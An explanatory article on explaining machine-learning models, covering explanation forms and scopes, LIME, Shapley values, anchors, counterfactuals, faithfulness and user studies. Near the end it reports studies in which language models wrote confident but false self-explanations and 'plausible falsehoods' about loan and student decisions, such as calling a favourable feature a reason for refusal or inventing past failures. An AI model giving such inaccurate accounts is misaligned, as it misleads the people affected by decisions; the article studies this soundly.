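# Multimodal and multiscope explanations of machine-learning models

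## What are the forms and scopes of explanation?

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm changes until the model's outputs match a set of examples reasonably well. The trained model can then turn new inputs into outputs, such as a photograph into a label, a loan application into a credit decision, or a question into a paragraph of text. An explanation describes, in terms a person can follow, what the model's outputs depend on. Explanations take forms such as pictures, sentences and rules, and their scope ranges from a single output to the model's behaviour as a whole.

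Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used only 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background along the bottom, and a husky otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

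Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people would notice that a classifier was using snow to tell wolves from huskies. They showed ten photographs with the classifier's labels to 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight labels were right; the two mistakes were a husky in snow, labelled "wolf", and a wolf without snow, labelled "husky". Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using, usually as one guess among several. The students then saw the same photographs with the regions that had counted most towards each label picked out. After that, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow. The sample is small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, and no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Seeing the photographs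 and answering the question a second time may therefore account for part of the change, though it is unlikely to account for all of it.

A person can't find a fault in a large neural network by reading its weights. According to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, one prediction can involve millions of multiplications, and a person has no chance of following them from input to output. Test scores can also fail to reveal a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. One of the words that drove its outputs was "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy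 fell to 57.3%. A second version, trained after many such words were removed, scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by the original test score would have meant choosing the worse classifier.

Interest in the problem now extends beyond researchers. The international standards body ISO (2025) has published a technical specification on ways to meet the explainability objectives of stakeholders, including industry and policy makers.

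### One behaviour in several forms

The students saw highlighted pictures, but other forms can express the classifier's dependence on snow equally well. It could be a sentence, such as "The label is 'wolf' because there is snow on the ground", or a rule, such as "if there is snow, then 'wolf'". The finding about the 60 further photographs already summarises many pictures. *Explanation modality* is the form of an explanation, such as text, image or rule. *Explanation scope* is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers, from one prediction to all of them. The two vary independently, as some made-up explanations of the snow classifier show.

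| | One photograph | Huskies in snow | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | The photograph with the snow highlighted | A row of such photographs | A representative selection of highlighted wolves and huskies |
| Text | "'Wolf', because of the snow" | "Huskies in snow come out as wolves" | "The label follows the snow, whichever animal is there" |
| Rule | While these snowy patches stay, the label stays "wolf" | If husky and snow, then "wolf" | If snow, then "wolf"; otherwise "husky" |

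Many visual explanations are based on *feature attribution*, which scores how much each part of an input, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, contributed to an output. A *saliency map* shows these scores as a heatmap over an image. One family of saliency maps uses gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel.

A *natural-language rationale* is a generated sentence that gives reasons for a model's output. Its wording isn't limited to what is in the input, which makes it easy to read but hard to check. Some systems generate the rationale after the answer, some before it, and some together with it.

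Explanations of text models are more alike in form, but they still differ. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes three forms for one fact-checking case, in which a model compares a claim about the Rodney King riots with a piece of evidence. Highlights pick out words, perhaps "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A free-text rationale explains in prose how the evidence bears on the claim. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Highlights can also cover single words or whole phrases. Single words do not show which part of the claim goes with which part of the evidence, so Sun pairs whole phrases, such as "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County".

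Much of the literature uses "multimodal" to describe the model rather than the explanation. In *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024), multimodal explainability means interpreting models that take in several kinds of data, such as text, images and audio. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) defines such a model as a function f: X₁ × X₂ × … × X_M → Y, with one input space for each of M kinds of data. From here on, a *multimodal explanation* is one that comes in more than one form, whatever kinds of data the model takes in. The snow classifier accepts only images, but a heatmap and a sentence together would be a multimodal explanation of it.

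Conversely, a model with two kinds of input can have an explanation in a single form. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) studied a system that takes an image and a text question about it. Given a photograph of a dog and the question "What animal is featured in this picture?", the system answered "dog". Their explanation was one word of the question, "What". For the same photograph, the system also answered "dog" to a question about the floor.

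### How the common methods work

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the method behind the highlighted huskies. It needs no access to the model's insides, only the ability to run the model on new inputs. For an image, the program first divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and records the model's output for every copy. Finally it fits a linear model to those outputs: a weighted sum with one weight per patch, in which copies closer to the original count for more. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

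L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g),

where f is the model under study, x the original input, π_x the weighting by closeness to x, L the weighted squared error between f and g, and Ω a penalty on complexity, for instance a cap on the number of patches. The fitted weights are the feature attribution. For text, words take the place of patches. The choice of parts sets a limit on what can come out. Ribeiro and colleagues give the case of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro": no selection of patches can explain it, because the tone is everywhere in the picture.

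Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction by a sum of this kind, and proposed setting the terms by Shapley values. These come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it jointly. In a model the features are the players. What they divide is the distance between the base value, which is the output to expect when one knows none of the features, and the output for the actual input:

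f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M,

with φ₀ the base value and φᵢ the share of feature i. To find the shares, one reveals the features one at a time, notes how far the expected output moves as each becomes known, and averages over every possible order.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the snow classifier's probability of "wolf" is 0.50 when nothing is known, 0.80 given the snow alone, 0.60 given the ears alone and 0.95 given both. The snow adds 0.30 if it is revealed first and 0.35 if it is revealed after the ears, so its share is the average, 0.325. The ears add 0.10 or 0.15 depending on the order, so their share is 0.125. The base value and the shares add up to the output: 0.50 + 0.325 + 0.125 = 0.95. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and they proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind that have it along with two other properties: an absent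 feature gets no share, and a feature's share doesn't fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation, since ten features have more than three million orders, so practical tools estimate the shares from samples.

Weights of either sort leave a reader unsure how far they apply. In the sentence "This movie is not bad", the word "not" pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive", and someone who carried that lesson over to "not good" would go wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues designed anchors with this difficulty in mind. An anchor is an if-then rule that the input satisfies and that practically fixes the output, however the rest of the input varies. For the sentence above, the rule is that both "not" and "bad" are present. Two numbers describe it. Write z for a randomly altered version of the input x. Then

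precision = P(f(z) = f(x) | the rule holds for z),

coverage = P(the rule holds for z).

If 40 of 1,000 altered sentences contain both words and the classifier labels 39 of those positive, the precision is 0.975 and the coverage is 0.04. Ribeiro and colleagues required a precision of at least 0.95 and, among the rules that reached it, preferred the one with the largest coverage. Adding conditions usually raises precision but lowers coverage. Both figures also depend on how the altered versions are generated. For images, the program keeps the patches named in the rule and covers the rest with another picture, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the results look quite unrealistic. An anchor for a husky would therefore list patches of one photograph, and a person would still have to look at them and identify them as "snow".

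A *counterfactual explanation* is a small change to an input that would change the model's output. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who would have received the loan with an income $10,000 higher. For the snow classifier, the change might be painting grass over the snow in a husky photograph. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes the ideal as the closest possible world in which the output differs, reached by altering the values as little as possible. But "closest" depends on how one measures distance, and the same paper suggests that several different counterfactuals will often inform people better than the nearest one. A counterfactual has a clear advantage over a fitted approximation such as LIME's because it reports an output that the model really gives.

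### From one prediction to the whole model

A *local explanation* explains one prediction. A *global explanation* covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset or input space. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines both as simple models that must approximate the original model f well on a region of inputs. For a local explanation of an input x*, the region is a ball containing every input within distance r of x*. For a global explanation, it is all of the input space that matters for the task. As r grows, a local explanation gradually becomes a global one, but it gets harder to find a simple model that still fits.

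Group-level explanations, which some authors call regional, lie between local and global ones. The group need not be a neighbourhood around one data point. It can be all working days, or all huskies in snow. *From Global to Regional Explanations* (2026), from MCML, a German research centre for machine learning, gives an example with a model that predicts bicycle rentals. Averaged over every day in the data, predicted demand rises around noon. But commuters ride at 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., and weekend riders go out around lunchtime, so the average curve describes neither group properly. Splitting the data into working and non-working days produces a curve that fits each group. *Regional Explanations* (2026) applies a similar idea to feature importance. Its method searches for groups in which a variable's importance hardly varies, then uses the group's figure for every member.

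Most global methods describe a model's average behaviour. As the bicycle example shows, a global account can be correct as an average and still mislead about nearly every case it covers. A reader also cannot safely generalise from a local explanation, because features that matter near one input may not matter overall. Analysts often build global summaries by averaging local explanations, as *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek, 2020) sets out, and the result depends on how they do the averaging.

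### Faithful, convincing or useful

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing the two. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may leave the judge worse off than no explanation. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify and so must fail somewhere. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is for a given task or kind of input than label it faithful or unfaithful.

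People cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, since anyone who already knew what the model computes would not need the explanation. Users performing well with an explanation does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would do well because they would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would have no connection to how the model reached its output.

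*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict the model's output on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe two ways to measure it. In forward simulation, people predict the output for an input they have not seen. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict the output for an edited version of the input. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, with a human or a language model as the predictor. That seems partly right, because if an explanation leads people to wrong predictions, either it misdescribes the model or they have not understood it. But people can also predict well without help from the explanation, so a high score should be compared with the score of people who saw no explanation.

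*Over-reliance* is accepting a model's output when it is wrong. For example, a student might believe the husky in the snow is a wolf because the classifier labeled it one. A plausible explanation can make over-reliance more likely.

### What makes a hypothesis about a model testable

A *model hypothesis* is a testable statement about what a model relies on or how it will behave. An example is "If someone pastes snow under a husky photographed on grass, the classifier's label will change from 'husky' to 'wolf'." This specifies a model and a kind of input, and it predicts an output that might not appear. "The classifier pays attention to the background" hardly qualifies, because almost any result would be compatible with it. One tests such a hypothesis by making an *intervention*, a deliberate change to an input or to the model's internals. Heatmaps also give rise to hypotheses. As Jacovi and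 Goldberg point out, a heatmap amounts to a claim about which parts of an input matter, and one can erase those parts and see whether the output changes.

The hypothesis should also specify its scope. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) distinguishes statements about one fitted model, statements about the population its data came from, and statements about causes in the world. Each kind needs stronger support than the one before. The snow classifier's reliance on snow is a fact about one model trained on 20 photographs. It does not follow that wolves live in snow, or that a classifier trained on other photographs would have the same fault.

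An explanation can make precise predictions that are false. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined language models trained to explain their own behaviour. Five other models used the explanations to predict what the explained models would do on altered inputs. The explanations contained confident, specific counterfactuals, many of them wrong. They helped the weaker of these five models but made the stronger ones less accurate than they were without any explanation.

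Even the snow classifier's behavior has two possible explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues report that it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background along the bottom of the image, so it may need snow, or any light background there may be enough. Testing it on a photograph of a husky on pale sand would help to separate these hypotheses. The label "wolf" would count against the first, and "husky" would count against the second.

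## What does each kind of explanation leave unsaid?

A heatmap cannot show whether the snow classifier responds to snow or to any light background. In a photograph of a husky in snow, it would highlight the same pixels along the bottom in either case. The sentence "'Wolf', because of the snow" specifies snow, but it is not guaranteed to be true.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a more extreme case, in which a network's saliency maps for one photograph of a dog look essentially the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps show which region matters, but not why it should count towards a dog or a musical instrument. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

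### Where, what and under which conditions

The same gap appears in models that researchers build to be understandable. ProtoPNet, short for Prototypical Part Network, classifies a bird by comparing patches of the photograph with stored patches from training photographs, called prototypes, and adding up the similarity scores. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, looked at a prototype that showed a bird's red, webbed feet. A person might expect it to match webbed feet. To find out, they made altered copies of many photographs, each with a small change to the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture, and calculated

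φ = g − ĝ,

where g is the similarity score for the original photograph and ĝ the score for the altered one. Hue turned out to matter most for this prototype and shape very little. The photographs of other species that matched it best also had red feet. Another prototype looked like a red eye but responded to light and dark stripes around the eye.

These scores provide information that the picture lacks, but they don't perfectly separate texture from shape, since smoothing away texture can also alter shape. One of the checks is also doubtful. Nauta and colleagues report no difference between scores from training and test photographs in a t-test, but p-values as small as theirs would normally indicate one.

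Showing more pictures of each prototype can also help. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) changed this type of model so that each prototype is a ball in the space of the network's internal features. Every patch inside the ball gets the same similarity score, so any training patch in it illustrates the prototype equally well. If the patches are all the same shade of blue but have different shapes, colour is the more likely explanation. If they share both colour and shape, as a row of red webbed feet would, the extra pictures don't show which of the two matters.

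A sentence can express things that highlighting cannot. "The label is 'husky' because there is no snow" refers to an absence, and a heatmap has no pixels to colour for it. A sentence can also name a relation, such as one passage contradicting another. But a sentence can fit a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin discusses models that predict whether someone will be arrested again after leaving prison, most of which use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, an explanation that cited the person's race might match the predictions fairly well but misdescribe the model.

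A rule makes its conditions and their limits explicit. One of Rudin's examples predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else, so a reader can work out the prediction for a 30-year-old with two prior offences. The rule can be this short because the data came in named columns. A photograph has no such columns, and if a person supplies the name "snow", the classifier may not distinguish snow from other things as that person does.

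### What people read into an explanation

These gaps would do little harm if people noticed them. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested whether people do, with 200 participants in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants read about a model that used seven medical measurements to predict whether a patient had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. About half read about a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and the rest read about a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions. Everyone saw four explanations, each for a different disease and patient.

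| Explanation | What it showed | Participants right about what it showed | What it did not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | A plot of how one patient's prediction changes with two measurements | 85% | How important those two measurements are |
| Feature importance | A bar chart of how much each measurement matters to the model overall | 68% | How a measurement influenced one prediction |
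| Counterfactual | A sentence giving a small change that would alter one patient's prediction | 53% | How important the changed measurements are |
| Model architecture | The whole equation or tree | 50% | The combined impact of the measurements |

Each explanation came with two statements, which participants marked "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart didn't show whether a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes, because the length of a bar doesn't indicate the direction of an effect.

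People did much worse on the open statements. They did best with the counterfactual, at 39%, and significantly worse with the other three explanations. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it less than twice on average. They most often over-interpreted the decision surface and the bar chart, which they also understood best and rated easiest. Participants who understood more of what the explanations showed were no better at noticing what was missing.

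Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On statements that the explanation settled, participants who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not. On statements it left open, those who answered incorrectly, by reading something into the explanation, were more confident. When each explanation was analyzed separately, this reversal was statistically significant only for feature importance and model architecture.

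Xuan and colleagues chose models simple enough to explain exactly, so unfaithful explanations cannot be the cause. But each explanation came with a single open statement, so differences between the four types may partly reflect how hard those statements were. The model architecture is a debatable case, because a reader able to do the calculation could work out any of the model's outputs from the whole equation. Participants may also have chosen "cannot infer" simply because they were unsure, which would produce the reversal in confidence by itself. However, the least confident participants chose it only slightly more often than average (1.95 times against 1.88), so this is unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

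### Choosing a second explanation

If people fill gaps with guesses, a second explanation could put facts there instead. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose a way to choose it. One begins by listing what the original explanation shows and what people are likely to infer wrongly from it. The second explanation should then meet four criteria:

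- **Novelty:** it contains information that the original lacks.
- **Granularity:** it can be broader or more detailed. Location may matter most to a model of house prices overall, while size matters most for one particular house.
- **Non-redundancy:** it does not repeat too much. Decision rules and counterfactuals make a poor pair, because both show which feature values lead to which output.
- **Coherency:** it has enough in common with the original for a reader to connect the two. A counterfactual for one person and a ranking of features across everyone fail this test, according to Xuan and colleagues.

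Three quantities go with the criteria. H(X) is the amount of intelligible information in explanation X, and I(X;Y) is the amount that X and Y share. What Y adds for someone who already has X is then

IG(Y,X) = H(Y) − I(X;Y).

The overlap I(X;Y) should be small, but not zero.

The main example is a model that predicts the risk of a heart attack. A feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most to a patient's high risk, ahead of blood pressure and exercise. The patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol would be enough. A counterfactual shows that a smaller change would work, with somewhat lower blood pressure and more exercise. A patient who saw only the counterfactual might conclude that blood pressure and exercise matter most, but the attribution shows that cholesterol contributed more.

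Suppose, using invented numbers, that the base value is 0.30 and that cholesterol adds 0.16, blood pressure 0.10 and exercise 0.06, for a risk of 0.62. A risk of 0.50 or more counts as high. Each feature's share is an average, so it does not predict what happens when only that feature changes. Subtracting cholesterol's share gives 0.46, but with lower cholesterol and everything else the same, the model might give 0.53, which is still high. The counterfactual shows that changing blood pressure and exercise together lowers the risk to, say, 0.48. This gives the patient one way to get below 0.50, but neither explanation shows whether lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. To find out, someone has to run the model with only that value changed.

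The formulas give less guidance than they seem to. The notation comes from Claude Shannon's information theory, where H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) measures uncertainty about a random variable, and mutual information is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). Both require probabilities, and Xuan and colleagues do not define any. They suggest estimating H from measures such as an explanation's length and number of features. They also define the "mutual information" I(X;Y) as H(X) ∩ H(Y), although intersection is an operation on sets, not amounts. The formulas are best read as describing two overlapping circles. If an attribution contains four facts and a counterfactual three, and they share one, adding the counterfactual gains 3 − 1 = 2 facts. The gain would still be 2 if neither new fact had anything to do with the patient's mistake. Choosing a useful pair requires studying users to learn which mistakes they make.

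The criteria also leave room for disagreement. The 2023 study suggested adding feature importance to a counterfactual, and the feature importance in that study was global. The 2025 framework gives the same combination as its example of an incoherent pair.

### Does the second explanation correct the mistake?

The 2025 paper reports no experiment with users, but a later one does. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The interviewees saw three explanations of one applicant's score: a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves, each showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. No single explanation was enough to answer all of the interviewers' questions, but the three together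 were.

When shown one explanation at a time, seven of the nine people interviewed took the features in the counterfactual to be the most important, and all nine judged importance from the shape or steepness of the curves. Showing the three explanations side by side did not reliably help. People tended to pick a favourite and use it for every question. One person had ranked the features from the curves, saw that the attribution seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the curves show importance. A chatbot that answered questions by bringing up a more suitable explanation did not reliably help either. One person still treated the features in the counterfactual as the important ones after reading the attribution, which is the mistake the heart-attack pairing is meant to prevent. A well-chosen pair of explanations can therefore fail, though nine interviews are too few to show how common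 this is.

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that explains why the current explanation cannot answer a question before offering one that can. They tested it with 316 people, who each saw either attributions or curves. One group had only the explanation, a second could also ask a chatbot that explained its limits but offered no alternative, and a third had the full chatbot. Everyone then answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that people recognised as such.

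| | Explanation only | Limits explained | Limits explained, second explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The gain looks real, because participants who had merely learned to answer "cannot tell" more often would have lost marks on the questions that the explanation could answer. The full chatbot improved accuracy on those questions too, from 67.6% to 80.4% for attributions. No group received a second explanation without hearing about the limits of the original. Xuan and colleagues left that group out because the approach had already done poorly in the interviews. The results therefore support adding a second explanation for people who have learned what the original cannot show, but they are not evidence that adding one is enough. The experiment also measured how well people understand explanations, not whether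 they make better decisions, for instance with text and images together.

### A philosophical argument for several explanations

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, argues that no single type of explanation could meet every need. Yao starts from the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, in which X causes Y if changing X would change Y or its probability. An explanation identifies something one could change, and which thing is relevant depends on the contrast in the question. For the snow classifier, two explanations are correct and neither can replace the other. The snow in the photograph explains why the classifier labelled this husky "wolf" rather than "husky", and the 20 photographs in its training set explain why it relies on snow rather than on the animal.

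Yao distinguishes four types of explanation. Diagnostic explanations identify what inside a model led to a particular output, and expectation explanations describe how the model behaves in general. Explications make an output understandable to a particular person. Role explanations justify using the model in its social setting, for example by describing who reviews its decisions. The types depend on one another, since an explication can suit its audience and still mislead if the diagnosis behind it is wrong.

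This is a better argument for combining scopes and purposes than for combining forms. Yao classes saliency maps, LIME and Shapley values all as diagnostic, so putting a heatmap next to a list of Shapley values adds no new type of explanation. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, give a reason that also applies to such pairs: different methods measure different things, such as relevance, sensitivity or interaction, and make different assumptions about the data. They compare the methods to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant. The comparison makes the methods look a little better than they are, because each man reports accurately on his part, while explanation methods can contradict one another.

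### Would an interpretable model remove the need?

Rudin thinks that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can understand directly instead of explaining black boxes. The usual explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know when. Anyone looking for faults now has two models to check, and by the same reasoning, a second explanation of this kind would add a third.

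Rudin also denies that understandable models must be less accurate. The short rule list about arrests performs about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool in the US justice system that needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger improvements came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. Rudin suggests a possible law that, for certain high-stakes decisions, would forbid deploying a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well.

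Rudin's argument for interpretable models is strong for data in tables with meaningful columns. Using such models avoids unfaithful explanations, but explanations can still be incomplete. The 2023 experiment used models of the kind Rudin recommends, and participants who saw the complete model were right only half the time even about what it showed. They were laypeople, and a trained analyst would presumably do better. But Biecek and Samek point out that as few as ten parameters can make even a linear model or a decision tree hard to analyse, and many real ones have hundreds or thousands. Yao adds that someone still has to check that an interpretable model works correctly and make its outputs understandable to the people who use them.

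Biecek and Samek also reply that Rudin's criticism is aimed at explanations that reassure users, whereas developers use explanations to look for faults, which is worth doing with any model. This only partly answers the criticism, since a wrong explanation can lead a developer to look in the wrong place. The developer can at least test the explanation by changing the input and running the model again. Rudin's later work also points towards using several views. *This Looks Like Those*, which Rudin co-wrote, modifies interpretable image classifiers to show several patches for each prototype, because a single patch often left the prototype's meaning unclear.

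## How are text, image and rule explanations of one decision produced together?

Researchers can train a single system to explain the same decision with both a picture and a sentence. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, built such a system to answer questions about photographs and to name the activity in a photograph. Given a picture of a hot dog and the question "Is this a healthy meal?", it answers "no", highlights the hot dog and generates a sentence that mentions the hot dog and its toppings.

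### A sentence and a map from one network

The system, called PJ-X, first answers the question. One network turns the photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of features, and another turns the question into a list of numbers. PJ-X multiplies the two and computes an attention map, which gives each grid cell a weight. It then combines the weighted sum of the cells' features with the question again and picks one of 3,000 possible answers.

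Next, PJ-X takes the photograph, the question and its own answer and computes a new attention map,

α(n,m) = exp(a(n,m)) / Σ exp(a(i,j)),

where a(n,m) is a score for the cell in row n and column m, and the sum runs over all cells. This second map is the visual explanation. PJ-X uses it to take another weighted sum of the image features, and a text generator turns that sum, together with the question and the answer, into a sentence, one word at a time. The sentence therefore depends on which cells the map highlights.

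Park and colleagues collected two datasets of human explanations to train the text generator. VQA-X has 41,817 explanations of answers to questions about 28,180 images. It leaves out questions like "What is the color of the banana?" because people find it hard to explain why something is yellow. ACT-X has 54,090 explanations for 18,030 images of 397 activities. Its annotators saw the correct activity and completed a sentence beginning "I can tell the person is doing (action) because". For some images, people also outlined the regions that best justified the answer. PJ-X did not train on these outlines, so it learned where to point only from the written explanations.

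Park and colleagues then compared both attention maps with the outlines. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the map and the people ranked the cells in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

| | Questions (VQA-X) | Activities (ACT-X) |
|---|---|---|
| Map used to produce the answer | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Map used to produce the sentence | 0.34 | 0.39 |

They conclude that learning to generate explanations improves pointing. That is plausible, but the second map also takes the answer as an input, which the first map can't, and this may account for some of the gain. Pointing also improved the sentences. Judges rated 45.1% of the VQA-X sentences as at least equal to a human explanation, against 40.1% for a version without the second map. For ACT-X the figures were 38.2% and 21.4%.

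The second map is more plausible than the first, but it can't have influenced an answer that PJ-X had already produced. The near-zero correlation for activities may mean that the network used cues people would not choose, as the snow classifier did. In that case, the second map would hide the problem. The first map is also only a rough guide, because masking a region with a high attention weight may not change the output, as Chirag Agarwal notes in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*.

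Park and colleagues also asked people to guess whether the system had answered correctly. The participants saw the image, the question and the correct answer, but not the system's answer. With both the text and image explanations, they were right 70.0% of the time for questions and 80.5% for activities, compared with 57.5% and 51.5% without any explanation. This does not show that the explanations were faithful, because the text generator receives the system's answer and can reveal it. For example, a sentence about vacuuming reveals a mistake if the correct activity is something else.

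### Rules learned around one image

*Explaining Black-Box Classifiers with ILP* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2018) combines LIME's idea of studying a model near one input with inductive logic programming (ILP), which searches for logical rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. These rules can capture relations that a heatmap cannot show, such as one object being larger than another or to its left.

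*Relational Explanations for Visual Domains* (Rabold, 2024) describes the experiment, which used computer-generated drawings of imaginary stone graves, labelled "iron age" or "viking". A grave counted as iron age if it had at least two of three features: a narrow shape, thick corner stones and a northward orientation. The rules that generated the labels stood in for a trained classifier, which made it possible to compare the explanations with the truth.

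To explain one iron age grave, the researchers took nine more iron age graves and ten viking graves, and described each as a list of facts. An ILP program called Aleph then looked for rules with a low cost:

cost = Σ c(e) over the viking graves covered − Σ c(e) over the iron age graves covered,

c(e) = 1 / (1 + d(e))²,

where d(e) is the distance between the drawing e and the drawing to explain. The original grave counts for 1, a grave at distance 1 for 1/4 and a grave at distance 3 for 1/16. A good rule therefore covers nearby iron age graves and avoids nearby viking graves.

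For a grave with all three features, Aleph produced the rule "if it faces north, then iron age". This rule is too broad, because a round, north-facing grave with normal corner stones is viking. For a second grave with the same three features, Aleph added another rule, "if it is narrow and has thick corner stones, then iron age". The two graves differed only in their number of stones, which had no effect on the label, so the difference between the explanations must come from the method, most likely from the small samples of other graves.

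In a harder version, a grave was labelled Iron Age if it had three neighbouring stones of increasing size. Aleph found one of the rules used to generate the labels and one incorrect rule.

A later method, LIME-Aleph, explains trained networks with rules that are connected to a picture. Rabold describes tests on images of coloured blocks. LIME first selects the blocks that matter most to the network's output. The program records how they are arranged, for example that a green block is to the left of a blue one. It then swaps the two blocks, both in the image and in the list of facts, and runs the network again. The new output determines whether the altered arrangement becomes a positive or a negative example, from which Aleph learns the rule. The rule therefore refers to the same blocks that are highlighted in the image.

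LIME-Aleph recovered the concept "green to the left of blue" exactly. It did less well with a "tower", which had a blue block at the bottom and a green and a cyan block on top of it in either order. When LIME selected three blocks, the rule required only that a cyan block stand on another block, and when it selected four, the rule required a cyan block somewhere above a blue one. Both rules fit every tower but also fit other arrangements. A person has to choose how many blocks LIME selects and supply the list of colours and relations, so the rule can't include anything missing from that list.

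### Turning scores into prose

Logical rules are easy to convert into sentences. A table of Shapley values is harder to put into words, but language models can now do it. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested five language models on decisions such as a refused loan. A conventional model made each prediction, and a program calculated Shapley values with SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method. The language model received the three features with the largest Shapley values, the applicant's data and the averages for accepted applicants, and wrote an explanation of up to 250 words. One applicant learned, for instance, that the requested repayment period of 48 months was far above the average of about 18 months for approved applicants.

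Each language model explained 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes or law school admission. Another language model extracted the claims from each explanation, and a program compared them with the original data. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. The table shows how often the claims were right.

| Language model | Feature's value | Direction of its influence | Order of importance |
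|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Most of the direction errors (86%) presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In data from Saudi companies, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour. In 37 of 39 cases, GPT-4o mini said it counted against them, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. Because more women than men had one to five years of experience, GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

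Some errors come from how the features are selected. In a third of the student cases, all three features with the largest values pointed towards passing, although the decision was unfavourable. The prompt therefore contained no obvious reason for the decision, and two of the language models generated a false one. Their explanations cited past difficulties in the records of students who had never failed a class.

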